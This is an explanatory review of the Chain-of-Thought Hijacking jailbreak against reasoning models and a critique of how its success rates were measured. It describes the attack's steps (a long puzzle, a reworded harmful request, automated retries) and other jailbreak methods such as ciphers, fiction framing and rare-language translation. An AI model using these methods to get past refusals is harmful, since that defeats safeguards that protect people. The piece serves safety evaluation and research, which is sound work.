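# Weakening refusal in reasoning models with long harmless puzzles

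## Reasoning models, refusal and how jailbreaks are measured

Chain-of-Thought Hijacking is a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Zhao, Fu and colleagues described it in October 2025 in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*. They found that models built to reason at length before answering often comply with a harmful request if they first work through a long, harmless puzzle. They reported success on 94% to 100% of test requests across four commercial models. This surprised people because earlier work had suggested that more reasoning would make a model refuse more reliably.

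The proposed explanation for the attack, refusal dilution, is that long harmless reasoning weakens an internal signal that leads the model to refuse. The attack could work even if that explanation were wrong. Judging whether the attack works, or whether the explanation is right, takes some knowledge of how these models produce text and what researchers count as a successful attack.

### From prompt to answer

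A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. It produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has already written. An ordinary chat model receives a prompt and writes an answer. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, a text of intermediate steps that improves its results in mathematics, programming and science. Special markers separate the chain of thought from the answer, and the company running the model may hide the chain of thought from the user. The answer depends on the chain of thought as well as the prompt, and the chain of thought can be far longer than the user's request.

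Reasoning before answering changes when a model can refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model's first token, such as "Sorry" or "Sure", is already part of its answer, so the decision to refuse has to come before it writes anything. In a reasoning model, the decision could come before the reasoning starts, at any point during it, or just as the answer begins.

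Researchers tested whether a model's reasoning affects refusal, using four open models and 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed with one another much more than answers that shared only the prompt. The model refused some prompts every time, but in general the chain of thought influenced refusal. An attack that steers the reasoning can work only if this influence exists.

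A newly pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further to refuse certain requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a public recipe that follows a typical order. The model first undergoes supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers that include safety data. It then undergoes direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to shift the model towards the preferred answer in each pair.

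Reasoning models differ widely in their safety training, and so in why they refuse. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to recall written safety rules and reason about them in its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model according to the verdicts of a safety-aware judge. By contrast, two of the models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied learned to reason by imitating the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and there is no record of any safety training of their own.

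These procedures make refusal likely on inputs that resemble the training data, but they don't install a general rule, so a model's behavior on other inputs depends partly on chance. Chang and colleagues gave 150 models, of one billion parameters each, the same safety training and compared which of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked on which model. Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. For two models from separate runs on the same data, with different random seeds, the correlation was 0.811. The best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was also the best for the other in only 27% of pairs from separate runs. These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. Still, the results are a reason to give more weight to an attack that works on several developers' models than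 to one with a very high success rate on a single model.

### Inside the model

Anyone who can query a model can measure a jailbreak's success rate from its responses. Evidence for refusal dilution has to come from the model's internal computations, so outside researchers can collect it only from open-weight models, whose parameters they can download.

In such a model each token becomes a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers (Qwen3-14B, the model that Zhao and colleagues examined most closely, has 40), and each layer adds something to it. The list at a given layer is the token's activation there. Researchers can read activations, average them over many prompts, and alter them while the model runs. An activation is also a point in a space of many dimensions, so researchers can measure how far it lies along a given direction in that space, and one such direction appears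 to track refusal.

A model moves information between tokens through attention. Each layer has multiple attention heads. For the current token, each head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to one. The head combines information from these tokens in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the current token's activation. Different heads pick up different information. Researchers can ablate a single head, meaning they remove its contribution, and see how the output changes.

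Refusal dilution is intuitively plausible because an attention head's weights add up to one. If a head spread its weight evenly, a harmful request of 50 tokens in a 500-token prompt would receive 10% of the weight, but only 0.5% after another 9,500 tokens of puzzle-solving. Real heads do not spread their weight evenly. They can put nearly all of it on a handful of tokens however long the text gets, and models could hardly find a detail in a long document otherwise. Dilution is therefore possible but not inevitable, and researchers have to measure whether it happens.

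### What an attack success rate counts

To measure how well a jailbreak works, researchers need a fixed list of harmful requests and a way to judge the responses. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compiled one of the standard lists, *HarmBench*, which has 510 harmful behaviours, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. Of these, 400 are text-only. They chose behaviours that most reasonable people would not want a public model to carry out. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compiled a shorter list of 100, *JailbreakBench*, drawing about a quarter of it from HarmBench and a related competition. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic to identify models that refuse anything that sounds suspicious. Zhao and colleagues ran their main tests on a fixed subset of 100 HarmBench requests and used JailbreakBench's standard to judge the responses.

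The attack success rate is the share of those requests for which a judge rules that the model complied. The judge is usually another language model, since reading thousands of responses by hand is slow and expensive. Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of their four commercial targets and their example of the model that writes the attack prompts. Using one model in all three roles doesn't discredit the results, but it is a reason for some caution. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges may over- or underestimate refusal.

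The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight older attacks in several ways. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model graded the responses for substance. The researchers read 50 of these responses from one target model and found that 31 were only translations of the request back into English.

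Keyword matching is a very low bar. On language models as judges the evidence conflicts:

| Source | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | Six judges against the majority vote of three experts, 300 examples | Agreement from 56.0% (keyword rules) to 90.7% (Llama-3-70B) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Keyword matching against a language-model grader, same attack | 96.0% against 2.7% success |

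In *GuidedBench* (2025), three chat models agreed with two human annotators on 88.5% to 97.1% of 700 randomly chosen responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports much worse results on 596 human-labelled HarmBench responses, where three chat models identified only 6% to 65% of the successful jailbreaks. A classifier built for the purpose identified 97.4% of them, but about one in six of the responses it marked as successful was a false positive.

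The worst figures are in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with more than 6,000 human labels in which the judges did barely better than chance. This is partly because the human labellers saw only responses that a first judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Judges are probably decent on easy cases and poor on doubtful ones, so an attack's score is less trustworthy when fewer of the responses are easy to judge.

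How far could a bad judge inflate a rate in the nineties? Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result when each request gets a single response:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge classifies as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it classifies as successes. If the judge classifies every real success correctly and the measured rate is 94%, the true rate could be as low as 50% only if the judge misclassified 88% of the failures, which would be a remarkably high error rate.

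Repeated attempts weaken this defence. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the attack success rate counts requests, not attacks, and under many protocols a request counts as broken if any of many attempts succeeds. If a single attempt works with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and 392 attempts, the number used in one published comparison, the chance is 98%. The same researchers also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output more random, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

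A judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts in the same way. If a judge mislabels 20% of failures as successes, and its errors are independent, ten failed attempts will produce at least one false success 89% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' procedure revises each prompt over repeated rounds, based on the target's earlier responses. Their percentages are therefore best read as the share of requests for which a search found a working prompt. The chance that any one prompt works could be much lower.

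### Compliance and usefulness

A model can fail to refuse and still be no help to anyone. Mazeika and colleagues ignore the difference on purpose: under HarmBench's criteria a malicious program counts as a success even if the code is wrong, because they wanted to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to know whether the answer would be of use to an attacker. Their judge decides whether the model refused, then grades the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both grades to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

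score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero, as does any other answer that gets the lowest grade for both specificity and convincingness. An answer graded 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1) / 2, or 0.75.

A convincing answer may be wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked for this without needing a weapons expert. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while others cut it by up to 92%.

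That loss seems to shrink as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The most capable, Opus 4.6, lost little under nearly all of them when it reasoned at maximum effort, although performance on reasoning-heavy tasks still tended to drop. A non-refusal from a strong recent model is therefore more likely to be a usable answer than one from a 2024 model. This remains a guess for Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, because the headline figures measure compliance, and making a model solve a hard puzzle as well could plausibly worsen its answer.

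### How precise is a rate from 100 requests?

A hundred requests is a small sample, and a 95% confidence interval gives a sense of how small. The Wilson interval suits rates close to 0% or 100%. For k successes in n requests, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 94 successes in 100, the centre of the interval is (0.94 + 0.0192) / 1.0384, or about 0.924. The square root is 0.0257, and multiplying it by 1.96 and dividing by 1.0384 gives a margin of about 0.0485, so the interval runs from about 87.5% to 97.2%.

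The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unreliable when the success rate is near 100%. For 100 successes in 100 it gives an interval of zero width, as if failure were impossible, while Wilson's gives 96.3% to 100%. The Wilson interval for 99 in 100 is 94.6% to 99.8%, which overlaps with the interval for 94 in 100, so a gap of that size is weak evidence that one model is more vulnerable than another. With only 50 requests, the Wilson interval for a 94% rate widens to 83.8% to 97.9%.

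These calculations assume that the requests are a random sample, which a hand-picked benchmark is not, and they account only for chance in which requests were chosen. If the judge counts too many responses as successful jailbreaks, the whole interval will be too high, and testing more requests will not correct this.

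## Success rates on commercial and open-weight models

Zhao and colleagues tested their attack on four commercial reasoning models, using only 100 HarmBench requests because each attack takes a lot of computation. It succeeded on 99% of requests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% with OpenAI's o4-mini, 100% with xAI's Grok 3 Mini and 94% with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They also ran their own implementations of three earlier jailbreaks aimed at reasoning models, using the original settings. The table gives success rates in percent.

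| Attack | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | 94 | 99 | 100 | 94 |
| AutoRAN | 5 | 69 | 61 | 47 |
| H-CoT | 11 | 60 | 66 | 65 |
| Mousetrap | 22 | 44 | 60 | 25 |

The best earlier attack worked on about two thirds of the requests for Gemini, o4-mini and Grok, so these models were already far from secure. Claude 4 Sonnet had held up much better, with no earlier attack succeeding on more than 22% of requests, so the puzzle attack's 94% success rate on it is the most surprising result in the table.

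The table doesn't show how often each model complied with the plain requests, without any attack. This hardly matters for Claude, since a model that complied only 5% of the time under AutoRAN presumably refused nearly all the plain requests too. It matters more for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking, on which Zhao and colleagues report 100% success, again without a figure for plain requests and also without comparison attacks. Some reasoning models refuse few harmful requests even when they aren't attacked. The open model s1-32B, which they used in a pilot study, complied with 51% of harmful requests when it reasoned normally. So the attack could have raised compliance much less on DeepSeek-R1, where it reached 100%, than on Claude, where it reached 94%.

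Two of these four models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Seed 1.6, were launched as online services without published weights, although Zhao and colleagues call all four open-source.

The eight models come from eight developers, so the attack probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one company's training. However, all eight are from 2025, and developers have since released newer models. Even on 2025 models, the success rate was not always close to 100%. In a smaller test on GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded on 68% to 76% of requests.

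### Three changes at once

The attack puts a long puzzle before the harmful request, rewords the request to fit the puzzle, and automatically revises the prompt and tries again after a refusal. Each of these could by itself raise the success rate above that of a plain harmful request. The rates in the table are for all three together, so they don't show how much the length of the reasoning contributes.

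This is easy to miss, because the notation in the paper leaves out the rewording. Zhao and colleagues write the ordinary case as

y ∼ π(· | x)

meaning that the target model π produces a response y to the harmful request x. They write the attack as

y ∼ π(· | p, x)

where p is a puzzle composed by a second model, the attacker. Taken literally, the request x stays the same and the puzzle is the only addition. But their own description has the attacker model work the request into the puzzle, and in the full example in their appendix the original wording never reaches the target. A more accurate version would be

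y ∼ π(· | p, x′)

where x′ is the reworded request, and where both p and x′ are the survivors of a search. A model that refuses x might accept x′ with no puzzle in front of it.

An attack that rewords a request and retries a few times can reach a success rate in the high nineties without a long puzzle. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 11 attacks on five models, two of which were OpenAI's open reasoning models, allowing up to 100 tries per request. The most successful attack, ReNeLLM, uses a language model to reword the request and place it inside another task. It succeeded on at least 97% of 200 HarmBench requests on every model and needed 3.9 tries on average. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, who used different models and a different judge.

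Two controls would help a lot in explaining the success rates, but Zhao and colleagues report neither. One would keep the reworded request and put a short puzzle in front of it. If the attack still worked on 90% of requests, length could explain very little, whereas a 30% success rate would make length look important. Short puzzles also tend to be easier, so a careful test would have to keep the difficulty constant. The other control would run the same loop without a puzzle, leaving the attacker model free to reword and retry, to show how much of the success comes from that search.

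Comparing successful and failed prompts after the fact would be a poor substitute. The loop optimizes prompts for both longer reasoning and compliance, so later prompts should produce longer reasoning and succeed more often, even if neither causes the other.

Zhao and colleagues also don't make clear how long the models reasoned in these tests. They say the attacks in general often took more than five minutes, but that time depends on how fast a company's servers produce text. They also mention a limit of 8,000 generated tokens "where applicable", but don't say whether it covered the commercial models' hidden reasoning. If it did, the reasoning in the main experiment was much shorter than the 47,000 tokens they later examined in Qwen3-14B.

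In the November 2025 abstract, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the attack "pads harmful requests with long sequences of harmless puzzle reasoning". In the latest abstract, the attack induces the target model to do the long puzzle-solving itself. The four headline rates are the same in both. The difference in wording matters because text that a user supplies might affect refusal differently from text that a model writes for itself. The newer wording fits the procedure better, though the appendix still lists harmless reasoning among the parts of the prompt.

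In an earlier version, Zhao and colleagues wrote that their results establish that chain-of-thought reasoning creates a new safety vulnerability. In the latest version, they write more cautiously that over-extended reasoning can weaken safety "under our jailbreak construction", which is a fairer reading because the experiment involved three changes.

### How many tries?

Zhao and colleagues do not state how many rounds their loop could run for each request, or how many it usually needed. This is probably the most important detail missing from the main experiment.

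If a prompt has a 30% chance of working on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An attack that fails 70% of the time would then seem to work almost every time. Similarly, a final success rate of 94% requires a success rate of only about 25% per try with ten independent tries, or about 13% with twenty.

Repeated attempts aren't independent, which can raise or lower the final success rate. A loop that learns from refusals should improve over time. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) has figures for PAIR, an older attack that also revises its prompts over several rounds. With one template on the small model Mistral-7B, PAIR succeeded on 19% of requests after one round, 42% after two and 53% after three. Using different templates also helped. The best of three templates succeeded on 69% of requests after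 three rounds, but at least one of the three worked on 88% of requests. The puzzles in Chain-of-Thought Hijacking can take several forms, so its search may also benefit from variety.

Repeating the attack helps much less if some requests fail every time. For example, if half the requests have a 60% chance of success on each try and the other half have none, the average success rate for a single try is 30%. After ten tries, the attack will have succeeded on about 50% of requests, compared with 97% if every request had a 30% chance on each try.

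Repeated tries at the same request do not seem to be independent in practice. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives results for single and repeated tries on several models, including Claude 4 Sonnet. An attack called Adaptive succeeded on 11.9% of single tries on Claude and on 44% of requests within 15 tries. Independent tries would have succeeded on about 85% of requests. On GPT-4o, the same attack succeeded on 4.5% of single tries and on 9% of requests within 15 tries, compared with about 50% if the tries had been independent.

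If an attack keeps failing on many requests however often it is tried, repeating it can't raise the success rate to 94%. For Zhao and colleagues to reach that rate on Claude, Chain-of-Thought Hijacking must have had a reasonable chance of working on nearly every request, at least after some revision, unless the judge was badly wrong. This doesn't mean that a typical prompt works most of the time.

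The number of tries also affects the comparison with earlier attacks. He and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on Llama 3.1 8B depended on how many tries they allowed. After five tries, TAP, which uses a language model to revise its prompts, beat best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request, by 60.5% to 43.5%. After 100 tries, best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Zhao and colleagues ran each comparison attack in its original settings, which is a sensible way to stay faithful to the earlier papers but gives the attacks different numbers of tries. If Mousetrap's 22% on Claude were the rate for a single try, ten independent tries would raise it to 92%. The CASCADE figures suggest the real gain would be smaller, but differences in the number of tries could still explain some unknown part of the gap in the table.

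The final success rate is the most important figure for judging the risk from a determined attacker with an automated tool, although companies can detect and suspend accounts that send one harmful request after another. Testing whether long reasoning weakens refusal requires the success rate per try, with and without the long reasoning.

### What did the judge count as success?

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge in the main experiment, as well as a target and the example attacker model. An earlier version of the paper mentioned two other judges, keyword matching and DeepSeek-V3.1, as a check on robustness. The latest version specifies that these were used in the experiments on the models' internals, so the results in the main table come from one judge.

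Gemini scored 99% as a target, while Grok scored 100%. If Gemini were lenient only towards its own answers, its score would stand out, so favouritism is not a convincing explanation for the results.

The low scores in the table also say something about the judge. For one response per request, the formula for the measured rate is equivalent to

measured rate = FPR + α × (TPR − FPR)

where, as before, α is the true success rate, and TPR and FPR are the shares of real successes and of failures that the judge approves. As long as the judge is more likely to approve a real success than a failure, the measured rate cannot be lower than the FPR. AutoRAN's measured rate on Claude was 5%. So on those responses the judge wrongly approved at most about 5% of failures, allowing for chance. Repeated tries would only make this limit tighter, since false successes accumulate.

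The judge therefore can't be approving everything, but it could still be strict with AutoRAN's responses and lenient with responses to puzzle prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that when a judge's error rates vary between attacks or between target models, comparisons can mislead even if everything else is standardised. The responses here probably do differ in difficulty, since a plain refusal is easier to classify than a response that solves a puzzle at length and then drifts into something related to the harmful request.

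*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) gives some reason to think the attack's measured success rates are too high. It compared evaluation methods and found that they generally overestimated success because they focused on whether a response had harmful content and gave too little weight to whether it did what the original request asked. Irrelevant material, such as code or role-play, caused many misjudgments. Attacks that failed did so mainly because the responses were unhelpful. Heavy disguise often prevented a complete answer even when the model interpreted the request correctly. Requests buried in logic puzzles are also heavily disguised, so they may have the same problem.

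A response can count as a successful jailbreak and still be of doubtful use, as the GPT-5 example in the appendix shows. The model works through the puzzle and then, without refusing, writes a long fictional scene on the topic of the harmful request. But much of the scene describes ordinary workplace confidentiality, and it is debatable how much practical help it would be to someone with the stated aim. This one example proves little about hundreds of other responses.

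The safest interpretation of the table is that the models stopped refusing and wrote something related to the request. How often they gave an attacker real help is unknown. A usefulness score, like the StrongREJECT score that He and colleagues report alongside the success rate, would have made this clearer.

The search loop could compound the judge's errors. Zhao and colleagues check each response for refusal during the search, but they don't make clear whether the same judge also gives the final verdict. If it does, one response wrongly marked as a success ends the search and is counted in the final results. Human readers could check for this with little effort by labelling a sample of the final responses, including the ones from Claude.

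Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text-based models on a subset of benchmark tasks and that automated judges may misjudge refusal. They also say that other routes to failure may exist, because they studied refusal mainly through activation directions and attention. They do not list the number of tries as a limitation, or the mixing of length with rewording and search.

### Re-runs by other researchers

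At least one other group has reproduced the headline result on a commercial model. In *Capability-Routed Guard*, Liu, Wu and Sakuma (2026) tested a defence against strong attacks, including Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, which they ran on HarmBench requests following the original procedure. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also describe DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max as highly vulnerable, and say this attack and another complex one frequently reached 100%.

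The results for the other attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro agree less well:

| Attack | Zhao and colleagues (%) | Liu and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | 99 | 100 |
| Mousetrap | 44 | 78 |
| AutoRAN | 69 | 57 |
| H-CoT | 60 | not tested |
| SEAL | not tested | 100 |
| FicDetail | not tested | 97 |

AutoRAN was well ahead of Mousetrap in the original experiment and well behind it in the re-run. Mousetrap's success rate changed by 34 points, which is large even for this field. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and ran them in settings matched to the original papers. Their success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, ranging from 16 points below to 20 points above. They considered only papers with results on JailbreakBench or AdvBench, an older list of harmful requests, so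 they excluded attacks tested only on HarmBench. They note that small changes to prompts or control flow can alter an attack's behaviour. This may explain the change in Mousetrap's results here.

SEAL, which hides the request in ciphers, and FicDetail, which surrounds it with fictional detail, both did about as well as Chain-of-Thought Hijacking on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The large margin in the original table partly reflects which attacks Zhao and colleagues chose for comparison. A rate near 100% on this model is no evidence that long puzzles have a special effect, because several kinds of disguise seem to be enough to succeed.

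The re-run also shares the original's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues generated prompts by the same procedure, stopped each attack at its first success and used a language model as the judge. Their result is good evidence that the whole procedure works on Gemini 2.5 Pro when other researchers run it, but, like the original, it can't separate the effect of length from the effects of rewording and retries.

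Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got far lower success rates with Chain-of-Thought Hijacking on very different targets, small chat models with three to seven billion parameters. *Unreal Thinking*, their paper, studies how to plant hidden behaviour in a model through training and uses the attack as a baseline.

| Target model | AdvBench (%) | StrongREJECT requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 33 | 22 |
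| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 | 9 |

Zhao and colleagues designed the attack for reasoning models, so these results are not failed replications. If refusal dilution is correct, models that don't reason at length should show low rates. But the rates could also be low because a model this small can't follow a difficult puzzle with a task hidden in it. The baseline is also a problem. DeepSeek-7B solved 39% of a set of school mathematics problems in its original form and 51% in the Chain-of-Thought Hijacking condition, which suggests that the researchers had also altered the model itself. The results are therefore weak evidence for any view of the attack.

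No independent group appears to have published a re-run of the puzzle attack on Grok 3 Mini or Claude 4 Sonnet. A re-run on Claude would be the more valuable. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* includes four attacks developed on open models and then tried on Claude 4 Sonnet, with 15 tries per request. Adaptive reached 44%, and the other three reached between 2% and 5%. The puzzle attack's 94% on the same model would be hard to attribute to a generally weak target, but so far it rests on one experiment, with one judge and an unstated number of tries.

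## Experiments that change how long the model reasons

Before the puzzle attack, it was reasonable to expect longer reasoning to make a model safer. A model that reasons before it answers can identify a harmful request, recall the rule that applies and refuse. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) built on this idea and introduced the training method that OpenAI later used on GPT-OSS-20B. Researchers can test the stronger claim that more reasoning of any kind makes refusal more reliable by making the same model reason for longer or shorter.

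### More reasoning for o1

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. They varied how much reasoning they requested and did not train the models against any of the attacks. They also varied the attacker's resources, such as the number of tries or the length of the malicious text.

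Most of the tasks had little to do with harmful requests. In one set, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer or multiply it by seven. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions. On these tasks, for a given amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

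Zaremba and colleagues chose such tasks because they have unambiguous rules and answers that are easy to check. Real safety policies are vaguer, and the results on harmful requests were mixed. One test combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks and averaged the StrongREJECT score over the worst tenth of responses to each request. By this measure, the models became safer almost steadily as they reasoned more.

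Forty testers also attacked o1-preview by hand at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 working prompts for each. The researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts that had worked on the other four.

| Requested reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked (%) | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 11.0 |
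| 2 | 30 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20 | 15.9 |
| 5 | 19 | 22.6 |

The model was clearly weakest at the lowest level, but it improved unevenly after that. The percentages may slightly exaggerate the benefit of higher levels, because all 80 prompts for level 1 had already succeeded at a higher level, whereas the 80 for level 5 included 20 that had succeeded only at level 1.

In one of the exceptions Zaremba and colleagues report, an automated attacker that could freely reword a harmful request, up to 25 times, usually succeeded within a few tries no matter how long the model reasoned. They attribute this mostly to grading. The attacker would remove any sign of bad intent, leaving a question the model's policies might allow it to answer, but the grader still compared the answer with the original request. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking also rewords and retries, so some of its successes could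 have the same explanation.

Extra reasoning doesn't help if an attacker can stop the model from doing it. One attack made o1-mini reason less, and the model was then easier to attack successfully. The same attack was much less effective on o1-preview.

Another exception appears to be an early instance of the puzzle attack, nine months before Zhao and colleagues described it. The amount of reasoning varied from case to case at any requested level. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases near the median. The researchers called this "nerd sniping" and suggested that the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. Their automated attacker sometimes found a way to cause this, making the model spend an abnormally large amount of reasoning on work unrelated to the policy.

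### The s1-32B pilot

Zhao and colleagues began with a pilot on s1-32B, in which the model complied with more harmful requests when it reasoned for longer. It complied with 27% of them when they cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally and 80% when the prompt encouraged long, step-by-step reasoning. Differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance even with only 50 requests per condition.

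The conditions differ in more than the length of the reasoning. In the short condition, the researchers replaced the model's own reasoning with fixed text. In the long condition, they changed the prompt to encourage the model to work carefully through the problem. This also presents the harmful request as a problem to solve, which could raise compliance even if the reasoning got no longer. A useful control would add an equally encouraging sentence that doesn't ask for more reasoning.

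The pilot also involved no puzzle, so there was no long stretch of harmless reasoning to draw the model's attention away from the harmful request. If longer reasoning did cause the rise, refusal dilution as Zhao and colleagues describe it is a poor explanation, and something else about long reasoning must make s1-32B more compliant. The pilot was a sensible reason to investigate further, but it isn't evidence for the mechanism they later proposed.

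### The GPT-5-mini test

In a later test, Zhao and colleagues ran the puzzle attack itself on GPT-5-mini, with 50 randomly chosen HarmBench requests at three settings of reasoning effort, which OpenAI lets users adjust. The intervals in the table come from the Wilson formula.

| Reasoning effort | Successes out of 50 | Success rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 36 | 72 | 58 to 83 |
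| Low | 38 | 76 | 63 to 86 |
| High | 34 | 68 | 54 to 79 |

The attack succeeded most often at low effort, but only four requests separate the best result from the worst. The interval around each success rate also contains the other two, so the test does not detect an effect of reasoning effort.

The test could easily have missed an effect of reasoning effort. With 50 requests per setting and success rates around 70%, a comparison of two settings has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true rates differ by at least about 26 points. A rise as large as the pilot's 53 points would have been obvious. If the settings count as independent samples, the 95% interval for the change from minimal to high effort runs from a fall of about 22 points to a rise of about 14.

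Zhao and colleagues varied the reasoning setting on one commercial model and found no sign that more reasoning makes the attack work better. This result doesn't rule out refusal dilution. According to OpenAI's documentation, the setting controls how many reasoning tokens the model generates, but Zhao and colleagues weren't sure that it controls length directly. A hard puzzle might also produce long reasoning at all three settings. Reporting the number of reasoning tokens next to each success rate would help show whether reasoning length actually varied.

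### Setting the length directly

With open models, researchers can control the length of reasoning directly instead of relying on an effort setting. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. They made each model reason until it had used up its budget, even if it would have stopped earlier, and then made it answer.

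Longer reasoning budgets helped most when the prompt contained an explicit rule. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its success at keeping a secret key from attackers rose from around 60% to 80%. Refusal of harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

Wu and colleagues went from almost no reasoning to far more than most requests need, without rewording the requests, and compliance did not rise. They used different models and a different set of requests from the s1-32B pilot, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, the contrast makes it more likely that the wording of the prompt caused part of the rise in compliance in the pilot.

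The same paper reports that longer reasoning made models less robust once attackers could read it. For harmful requests, robustness fell by 20% to 40% as the budget grew. With planted instructions, one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20%. This sounds like refusal dilution, but Wu and colleagues were measuring something else. They counted a failure whenever the reasoning itself contained unsafe material, even if the final answer was a refusal, and a longer text has more chances to contain some. If each token has at least a probability p of being unsafe, whatever came before it, then for a chain of L tokens:

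probability of at least one unsafe token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. The increase doesn't require anything inside the model to weaken. It is dangerous where a company shows users the full chain of thought, since an attacker could copy harmful instructions from it and ignore the refusal that follows. But it doesn't explain why a model would stop refusing in its answer.

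*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did find that reasoning length affected safety in DeepSeek-R1 models ranging from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models complied with harmful requests most often when they reasoned for their normal length. They were safer when their reasoning was very short or was forced to continue well past its usual end, and safest when they skipped it. This doesn't fit a theory in which longer reasoning alone makes models steadily safer or steadily less safe.

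Jiang and colleagues also observed that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. That is weak evidence about the effect of length, because a refusal takes a sentence or two and a harmful answer may take pages.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) report a more recent experiment, the largest of this kind, in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them already written as jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless ones that models are prone to refuse. They stopped the reasoning at various fractions of its natural length, or prevented the model from ending it. With more reasoning, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more often with harmful prompts, and they refused fewer harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B complied less often with harmful prompts and refused more harmless ones. Forcing any of the models to reason past their natural stopping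 point made little further difference.

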